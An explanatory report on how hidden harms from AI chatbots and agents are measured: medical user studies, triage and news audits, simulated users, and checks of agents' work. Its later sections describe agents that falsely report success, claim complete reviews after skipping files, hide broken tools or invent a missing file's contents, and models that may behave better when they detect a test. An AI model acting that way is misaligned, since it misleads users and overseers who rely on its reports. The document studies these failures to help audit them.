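The group without chatbots had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users had named one, for example, about 47% of the comparison group would have. Chatbot users chose the correct action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, with no clear difference from the comparison group. The models alone averaged 56.3%.

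The conversations went wrong in two ways. First, users left out information that the model needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found this problem in the user's first message in 16 of them. Only seven of these users supplied more symptoms later. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations.

The second problem was that users were barely better than chance at separating a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. A chatbot suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of its suggestions were correct. Users listed 1.3 conditions on average in their final answers, and 39% of those were correct. Choosing blindly from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time.

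Users also can't tell when a chatbot gives inconsistent advice, because each person sees only their own reply. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they tested are far behind those of late 2026. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem, since the older models succeeded in 94.9% of cases on their own. A newer model would help if it prompted users for missing symptoms or made clear which of its suggestions mattered most. Testing whether it does would require a new trial with people, because AI-simulated patients did not reproduce the human results. The participants were also paid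 £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or read the reply more carefully.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but at most about a third of users' final answers included one. A developer who checked only whether the transcript contained a right answer would miss much of the problem.

### How often people check, and what they check

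In everyday life, people can look things up. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never checked its answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common method was to search for more information online. About 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy, and 81% said they had come across a false one in the past month. The 81% includes only people who noticed a false answer, so, like a count of complaints, it misses the errors that users didn't notice.

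The same team then tested how well people judge accuracy. In June 2025, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The team randomly assigned each person a right or wrong answer. The wrong dose was five times the correct starting dose, and the wrong physics answer came from multiplying force by mass instead of dividing.

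On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63, a difference of 0.16 SD. Some screenshots also carried a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. The sign shifted ratings by 0.15 points, about the same as the difference between correct and wrong answers.

The researchers then told participants whether the chatbot had been right. Trust in the wrong answers fell sharply, and the gap in trust between right and wrong answers widened from 0.08 SD to 1.9 SD. Participants clearly cared whether an answer was correct, but most could not tell on their own. They were judging a picture of somebody else's conversation, so they had less reason to think hard than a patient about to take the drug.

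Surveys can't show whether people check the answers that need checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen and a web search button below it, while a browser extension logged the pages they opened. The chatbot was wrong on three of the questions, chosen at random for each person.

Eighty-two people opened an ordinary, non-AI website for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Some of those 63 asked the chatbot follow-up questions or consulted another AI, and only 13% of participants did no checking of any kind. In this experiment, checking was mostly a personal habit and seldom a response to a suspicious answer. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. General distrust of chatbots and a feeling that the question was too hard for one were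 much better predictors.

Checking didn't always help. People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, while people who consulted another AI were slightly more accurate. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results tend to mislead. One was which animals other than primates first recognized themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was dolphins, but the chatbot's wrong version said elephants. Searching would probably help more on easier questions. Participants also chose whether to consult another AI, so those who did may have been more accurate anyway.

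### The chatbot's manner

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a friendly style makes people more likely to accept errors. Half of the participants, chosen at random, used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, while the rest saw the same information in neutral language. The friendly version roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer. This evidence is weak because the result was barely statistically significant, the team ran many such tests, and the friendly chatbot didn't make people measurably less accurate.

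In a smaller study, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) found that style had a much larger effect. They interviewed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, who look after mothers and newborns, often with no supervisor nearby. None had used an AI chatbot of this kind before. Each worker looked at four mocked-up exchanges, half of which contained wrong advice, and said whether she would follow the advice.

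The workers were trained, and the questions came from their own curriculum. On routine questions with a clear answer in the official guidelines, such as when to give a vaccine, they accepted 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family refuses a hospital birth, they accepted 61.7% of the incorrect answers. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they would still have acted on most of the bad advice.

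Those averages combine four versions of the chatbot, which gave the same advice in different voices. On routine questions, the workers accepted 90% of the wrong answers from a version that told stories about a fellow health worker, but only 9% from a version that spoke for the health department. These percentages come from very few answers (apparently 18 of 20 and 1 of 11), but the pattern was the same on hard questions, at 100% and 7%.

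In interviews, workers said the storytelling version felt like a colleague confirming what they already did, while the official tone made them stop and compare the advice with their training. The chatbot falsely told one worker that a child who misses a measles vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but because the chatbot said a colleague had advised the same, she assumed it was a new rule she hadn't yet learned.

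The storytelling version was also the favorite in side-by-side comparisons, winning 53 of 61, while the health department version won 11 of 61. A developer choosing between the two by user ratings would have picked the one whose mistakes the workers accepted more often. The health workers saw only fixed exchanges, and the people given a friendly or neutral chatbot used it for a single session, so neither study shows how the effect would develop over weeks of real use.

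### Why good advice can hide the bad

People can gain a lot from an adviser whose mistakes they rarely catch. Suppose someone would get half of a set of two-choice questions right alone, and asks a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. When the two disagree, the person gives way in 80% of cases, regardless of who is right. The share of correct decisions is then:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

This person's accuracy has risen from 50% to 86%, even though they can't tell good advice from bad. The chatbot gets five of every 100 questions wrong, and on an average of 4.5 of those the person also ends up with the wrong answer, either because they already believed it or because the chatbot persuaded them. They would have good reason to be satisfied, and the developer would hear about almost none of the errors.

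There is some evidence of such gains. In Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues, advisers argued for the correct answer in either all or half of the first four conversations, and the accuracy of participants, some of whom had human advisers, rose from 50% to 69% on those questions. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors using a language model diagnosed slightly better than doctors without one, though worse than the model alone. The newest model in the experiments described here is GPT-5, from August 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should increase the gains, but people who encounter fewer mistakes get less practice at spotting them.

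What people learn about a chatbot depends on how soon they find out it was wrong. A programmer who runs faulty code often finds out within seconds. Jones and colleagues point out that for many other kinds of advice, the feedback is late, unclear or missing. They tested only immediate, certain feedback and no feedback at all, so their results don't show how much people learn from hints that arrive months later.

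In medicine, the outcome often misleads people about the quality of the advice they got. Most headaches pass whatever the person does, so someone a chatbot wrongly tells to lie down will usually feel better and trust it more. A poor choice of pension fund may take decades to show, and a rising market can hide it in the meantime. A badly worded will may cause no trouble until the person who wrote it has died.

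## Audits with simulated users and known answers

An auditor who already knows the right answer can score a chatbot's advice immediately, without waiting to see how it affects someone's health or savings. The auditor can also count errors that a real user would not have noticed.

### The steps of an audit

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for medical questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. They describe the audit in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

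An audit starts with questions and an answer key. The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. For each of the 60 cases, three doctors independently decided whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department immediately. Their answers agreed closely. Half of the cases had a single right answer, and for the other half, either of two neighboring levels of urgency counted as correct.

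The next step is to write personas. Ramaswamy and colleagues made 16 variants of each case by changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as poor insurance. This produced 960 messages.

The researchers sent the messages through the ChatGPT Health website, as a customer would, and opened a new conversation for each. Testing the bare model is quicker but leaves out the instructions, filters and warnings that a company adds to it. For instance, ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a suicide helpline, which a test of the bare model would miss.

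Auditors then have to score the replies. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, so nobody had to interpret its advice. When replies are in prose, scorers should not know which chatbot wrote each one, because their opinion of a company could affect the scores.

In the cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health was right 93% of the time when the patient needed a doctor within weeks, but only 48% of the time in emergencies. In 33 of 64 emergency replies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended too much care in 83 of 128 replies to people who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

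The last step is to weight the results by how often real users ask such things. The 64 emergency replies concerned only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health recognized the emergency in all 128 replies. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix:

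share of emergencies missed = share that are like the harder cases × 51.6% + share that are textbook cases × 0%

| Mix of emergencies | Share like the harder cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Main test only | 100% | 52% |
| Both tests pooled (192 replies) | 33% | 17% |
| Invented example of real use | 10% | 5% |

Nobody knows the real mix of cases. Conversation logs show how many people mention wheezing but not how many of them were having an emergency, so even the weights have to be based partly on outside data, such as hospital records.

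An average error rate can also hide the most serious errors, because a missed emergency, which can kill, counts the same as an unnecessary appointment. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), a study of questions about breathing problems, avoids this by reporting high-risk cases separately. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4.7% of its 150 replies, but in 8% of the 50 replies to high-risk cases. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 22%. If high-risk cases made up one in 20 questions instead of one in three, ChatGPT-5.5's overall rate would fall to about 3%, but a person with a high-risk problem would be in just as much danger.

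### How the answer format changed the result

The 52% figure also depended on how Ramaswamy and colleagues asked for the answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied whether the message used the original wording or sounded like a patient, and whether the model answered with a letter or in prose. Two AI judges converted the prose answers into letters. On the four emergency cases behind the 52% figure, the results were:

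| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Replies scored as too little care |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Like a patient | Prose | 50% |
| Like a patient | Letter | 21% |

With patient-style messages, every prose answer that counted as an error had advised care within 24 to 48 hours, which usually meant the same day in cases without test results. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges scored only the main recommendation, not the conditions attached to it. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers depended on information missing from the message and 37% asked the patient a question, but a test that ends after one message never provides that information or a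 reply.

Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 of its prose answers but none of its 25 letter answers.

Even the answer key was open to dispute. A doctor reviewed a small sample of replies, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues had deliberately weighted towards difficult ones. The doctor's own view of the right care matched the key in only six of 15 contested cases. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. Some of what the audit counted as chatbot error may therefore be disagreement among doctors.

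All this makes 52% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but it doesn't show the service is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and the format may have changed the advice the models gave, not just how it was scored. Also, a plan that starts with "check your ketones" works only if the patient checks them.

The two teams disagree about whether real patients would fare better or worse than the written cases suggest. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test lenient, because real people leave out symptoms that a written case includes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real people can answer questions. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, some people who left out symptoms at first added them later, which suggests that follow-up questions would draw out some of the missing symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose settling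 the matter with longer tests with scripted patient answers.

### Audits of news and public information

In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, published a test of 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The six chatbots tested mostly debunked the stories and did better than four search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

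Comparing chatbots with search engines makes this test more useful than scoring the chatbots alone. People who stop using a chatbot for news will get it somewhere else, so a chatbot's error rate shows harm only when compared with the alternative's.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored the answers (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, 2026). The questions covered subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. No chatbot repeated the main false claims that circulate on the most sensitive subjects, but some presented outdated rules as current or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Someone in Scotland who doesn't know that the Scottish rule differs has no reason to complain about a clear, correct account of the English one. Some answers also changed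 from day to day, which an audit on a single day would have missed.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) describes the largest and oldest of these audits. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led a test by 22 such broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organizers removed the chatbots' names, and 271 journalists scored 2,709 answers.

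The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim, affected 31%, and inaccurate facts or quotations affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, by far the highest rate, mostly because of its sourcing. But it did best on factual accuracy, with significant errors in 14% of its answers, compared with 16% to 20% for the others, so the overall ranking does not show which chatbot is most likely to misinform users.

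The results also varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The audit gave all 30 questions equal weight, so the 45% figure doesn't account for how often people ask each one.

Some features of the design probably raised the figure and others lowered it. Even with the names removed, the journalists knew that an AI had written every answer, and broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences. However, the organizers rechecked every significant problem the journalists reported, which removes false alarms but does little to find errors the journalists missed.

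Audits like this go out of date quickly. In the BBC's part of the results, the rate of significant problems fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although newer models had long since replaced the ones tested, such as GPT-4o.

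### Measuring how often models guess

The chatbots in the broadcasters' audit declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures each model's tendency to guess instead of declining and reports it as a "hallucination rate".

That rate is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong. It covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and it is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know:

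hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines the other 8. Its rate is 60%, because it gave a wrong answer rather than declining on 12 of the 20 questions it didn't get right. Another model gets 40 right and 6 wrong, and declines 54, so its rate is 10% (6 of 60). Yet 13% of the answers each model gives are wrong (12 of 92 and 6 of 46). The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, but a user also needs to know how often that happens.

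The rate still matters for hidden harm because a user who is told "I don't know" can look elsewhere, while a confident guess looks the same as a correct answer.

### Changing one detail

In a paired audit, auditors send the same question twice and change one detail of the persona, such as the user's age, dialect, politics or claimed expertise. This can expose unequal treatment that users can't see from their own answers alone. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) describes earlier audits that used names or dialects to suggest who was writing. In one, a GPT model was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people with names common among Black Americans, and *Little Women* to people with women's names.

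In the ChatGPT Health audit, a simulated 27-year-old user wrote about having thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The suicide helpline banner appeared all 16 times when the message gave only symptoms and history, but never when it also included normal test results, which should have made no difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tried more scenarios, and the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. Complaints would not reveal this failure, because a user who never saw the banner could not report it missing.

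Recommendations also shifted more often when the message included a comment from a friend or relative, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." In cases with two acceptable answers, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 replies with such a comment and 8 of 240 without one. Most of the shifted recommendations were still acceptable.

The effect of patients' race was harder to judge. ChatGPT Health recommended too little care for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, a gap that could easily be chance. The data were compatible with anything from 8 points in Black patients' favor to 14 points against them. In one ketoacidosis case, the error appeared in four of eight replies to Black patients and one of eight to white patients, but one case with so few replies is weak evidence because chatbots can answer identical messages differently. If the replies were independent, an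 auditor would need roughly 2,800 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-point gap. Comparing replies to matched versions of the same case lowers that number, but 16 variants of each case were still too few to rule out unequal treatment.

The right reply sometimes depends on who is asking. A 13-year-old and a 30-year-old who ask for an extreme diet plan, for example, should get different replies. An auditor who varies age or expertise therefore needs an answer key for each persona, while one who varies race in a case where it has no medical relevance can just check whether the replies differ.

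### How AI-played users differ from people

The audits described so far used fixed questions. To test a longer conversation, researchers often have an AI play the user, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues checked whether this works by repeating their medical experiment with an AI in place of each participant. The simulated patients got better results than the real participants and did not vary in the way people did. Their scores were also only weakly related to how people had done with the same chatbot and scenario, so the simulation did not reliably predict even where people would have trouble.

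Exam scores did not predict users' results any better. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing test questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using those models succeeded at their own task.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people and 31 AI models as customers in the same 165 airline and shopping service tasks, all handled by the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. An auditor who used the simulation with the highest success rate would have recorded 39% fewer failures than people experienced.

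The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They tended to give every detail at the start, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never wrote a short one. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits improved, but it resembled those people less overall.

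Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so an auditor can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulated users substituted least well for speakers of African American English and Indian English, which is a particular problem for audits that test whether a chatbot serves these speakers worse.

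Simulated users remain useful despite these findings. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a polite, well-organized simulated patient, the advice is still dangerous. But the simulation can't establish how often real people would receive such advice, or that a chatbot with a good score is safe for them. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to see whether the conclusions hold.

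### Memory and the recognition of tests

Ramaswamy and colleagues started a new conversation for every message, as did the public broadcasters. This kept one question from affecting the next, but it also meant neither audit could find harms that develop as a chatbot learns about its user. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation may give a regular user different advice than it gives a new one.

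Cha argues that researchers can find such harms only by working with real users over time. Cha says most audits assume that researchers can define harm apart from real use, that members of a demographic group experience it alike, and that it stays the same. But a user might at first enjoy food suggestions based on their culture and later find them stereotyped, even if the suggestions haven't changed. Another member of the same group might never object. Cha proposes letting users mark harmful replies as they occur and, if they wish, explain the problem.

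This is an argument, not an experiment, and it concerns only harms that users can identify themselves. Marking replies would not help someone who trusts a wrong drug dose, however long they had used the chatbot. To find such errors, an auditor could have volunteers ask the chatbot questions with known answers from their own accounts, and compare the replies with those from a new account. Volunteers would have to give up some privacy, since the replies might reveal what the chatbot remembers about them. Cha warns that reporting harms also takes work, and that this work would fall most heavily on the people the chatbot's default behavior suits least.

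A more general problem is that a model may detect a test and behave differently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models do this. An exam-style message with four lettered options and a ban on follow-up questions is easy to distinguish from a worried patient's message. If a model makes fewer errors when it detects a test, the audit will underestimate the errors users encounter, and a larger sample will narrow the margin of error without correcting the underestimate.

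Auditors can make their tests harder to recognize by copying the wording, spelling and length of real messages and by using ordinary accounts. They also need new questions for each round, because once they publish a question and its answer, a developer can correct that one reply without improving the rest. Developers can also compare a model's replies to the auditors with its replies to similar questions in their logs. If the model recommends seeing a doctor far more often to the auditors, the audit's error rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary users.

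## Comparing AI agents' reports with what they did

Auditing an AI agent requires a different kind of answer key, one that describes how the bookings, files or account records it works on should look when it finishes. A false success occurs when the agent reports that it finished a task but the result doesn't match the key. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way has no reason to follow up, and may find out weeks later that it never went through.

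Users often have little choice but to rely on an agent's report of its work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half their working week.

### Checking the database

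To count false successes, researchers need tasks whose correct outcome they know. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used published results from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. An AI plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records. The agent fails if a program finds that the final state of the system differs from the one that correct handling would have produced.

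Advani sorted the failed runs by how the agent's last message described the outcome. Phrases like "has been processed" counted as claims of success, and phrases like "I'm unable to" as admissions of failure. Hand labels for 200 of these runs matched this sorting 91.5% of the time.

The 9,876 runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Agents failed in 1,730 runs, and 616 of those (36%) ended with a false claim of success. The agent admitted failure in another 44%, and the remaining messages were ambiguous.

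These percentages describe failed runs only, whereas a customer needs to know how often a claim of success is false. In the airline and shop tasks, agents falsely claimed success about 600 times and really succeeded about 4,500 times. If every real success also came with a claim of success, the share of false claims was:

600 ÷ (600 + 4,500) ≈ 12%

A more capable agent would fail less often, which would lower this figure even if it were no more honest about its failures.

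False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently. Advani treats the link between independent checks and fewer false successes as a hypothesis, because only one set of tasks allowed such checks and it produced just 15 false successes. The share also varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs its reasoning consisted mostly of arguments that an action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

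Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps for email, payments, music and shopping. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their prose. Agents declared success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they declared an outcome. They used GPT-4o and other old models, and the count covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always recorded "success". The figure also leaves out agents that stopped without declaring an outcome, so it isn't comparable with the 36% from tau2-bench. Agents that failed the easiest AppWorld tasks were more likely to declare success (88.2%) than those that failed the hardest (70.1%).

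### Finished work in the wrong place

False reports also turn up in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between programmers and coding agents on public software projects. In one, the agent had to update a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request drew on a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main copy, so the pull request was not updated.

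The merge, the tests and the upload were real. The programmer became suspicious only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another upload, which changed nothing, and then found the mistake and sent the work to the right copy. Checking whether the pull request contained the new work would have exposed the problem immediately.

Yang and colleagues first collected claims like this one, which the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. Others misreported a test result or credited work to the wrong version of a program. The sample includes only false claims that users caught, so the 69.3% does not measure how often agents make them.

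To estimate how often agents' reports contain false or unsupported claims, the team checked 435 reports from a separate random sample of sessions against the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports, or 37%. Some of these errors were minor, such as a wrong count. The programmers had chosen to publish their logs, and sessions whose work they abandoned may be missing, so the rate could be quite different inside a company.

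In the cases that users challenged, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long repairs raised the average time, and the median was 5.6 minutes.

### Reviews that skipped files

Some jobs leave no final state to inspect. If an agent is asked to review 50 files and reports no problems, the result looks the same whether it opened all of them or only ten. The difference is recorded in the log of its commands. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used such logs to build a test called OverclaimBench in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

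The test has five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All five were feasible, and the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once. The team tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, in a total of 1,140 runs, and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

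By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. An AI judge then compared each report with the list of unopened files. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each job, to see whether the skipped files mattered.

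| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more, but their users knew that the skipped files still needed checking. The rate was higher for these agents partly because many of the admissions came in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find.

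Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long and spread the evidence across many files because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the 67.9% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. In another experiment with six of the models, they required agents to hand parts of the job to helper agents. More of the reviews were then complete, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones were still misleading, depending on the model. More capable models were no more likely to disclose the gaps they left.

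### Broken tools and missing files

OverclaimBench contains only jobs that an agent could have finished. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) set up 200 tasks that an agent could not complete as instructed and counted how often it hid the problem. The table gives averages for 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Obstacle | Agent hid the problem |
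|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was nearby | 53.6% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% |
| The file to download didn't exist | 60.7% |

For the file with a similar name, the figure counts only agents that used its contents without disclosing the switch. In 45% of cases where the file to download didn't exist, agents invented its contents and saved them as if they were the real document. A user who looked in the folder would have found a file there, so anyone checking an agent's work has to check what a file contains as well as whether it exists.

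Part of the problem was that many tasks required answers in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to report a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three of the models, the share of hidden failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. In a separate test, they told the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual, and the share fell from 64–83% to 25–50%.

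### Why AI judges miss false successes

AI models reading ordinary chats have found many failures that users never mentioned. Models did much worse when Advani asked five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to tell false successes from real ones in tau2-bench transcripts. Advani scored each model by how often it would find a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The highest score, across all five models and several sets of instructions, was 0.64.

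The judges took a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. But an agent that only claims to have issued a refund ends with much the same message as one that has issued it. The judges were good at recognizing failures that the agent admitted, but developers need the least help with those.

The closing message can't be the whole explanation, because removing it raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. Giving that judge the full task specification didn't help. In AppWorld, where there were no closing messages, the judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had looked things up without changing anything.

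Advani trained a much simpler program on word patterns in runs whose outcomes were known. It did better than the AI judges, scoring 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If staff had time to review a tenth of all runs, the program's choices would include 72% of the false successes, and the best AI judge's would include 13%. Half of the runs the program flagged would be false alarms, though, and its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. A company would therefore have to check the outcomes of some of its own runs to train such a program.

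Newer judges can do better, especially with more precise instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the coding agents' reports along with the records of their work. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of those human annotators had identified. It caught 87%, with fewer false alarms, when it was told to compare each claim with the records and given a list of common kinds of false claim. These results aren't directly comparable with Advani's, because the annotators judged the claims from the same records instead of checking the outcome separately.

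### Training that rewards the look of completion

Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that a grader scores highly. The grader may be a program, a person or another AI. A grader that sees only the final report can't distinguish work the agent did from work it only claimed to have done.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a report of a complete review, 0.6 to a report that admits gaps, and 0 when it catches a false claim. An agent that has read half of the files then gets 0.6 for admitting it. If the grader catches a share *c* of false claims, claiming a complete review earns on average:

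(1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × 0 = 1 − *c*

Training then favors false claims unless the grader catches more than 40% of them. These numbers are invented, but a grader easily swayed by confident language would have a low *c*.

Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the habit could form without any false claims during training. If the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did the work it reported, the grader would never have had to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on long and tedious jobs. Another possible cause, according to Guo and colleagues, is that an agent often receives a tool error as one line of text among many and may treat it as a minor glitch.

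The evidence for these explanations is indirect. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite an AI simulator that learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its scores from AI judges without making it more accurate.

OpenAI responded to the o3 problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the later GPT-5 never hid that a file didn't exist, but it hid a broken file reader in 62.5% of cases. The GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. This suggests that models may learn to be honest about particular obstacles without becoming honest about unfinished work in general. Neither team could test this directly, because that would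 have required comparing the same model with and without the training.

### Error and deception

A false report may be an honest mistake. The log of the agent that reported "Done" showed a successful upload, and nothing in the account suggests the agent knew the destination was wrong.

In other cases the agent's own record contradicted its claim. An agent that Guo and colleagues tested looked for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto, logged "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose. OverclaimBench counts a claim as false only if the agent's record contradicts it. In such cases the agent had evidence that its claim was false, but it may have lost track of what it had done during a long job.

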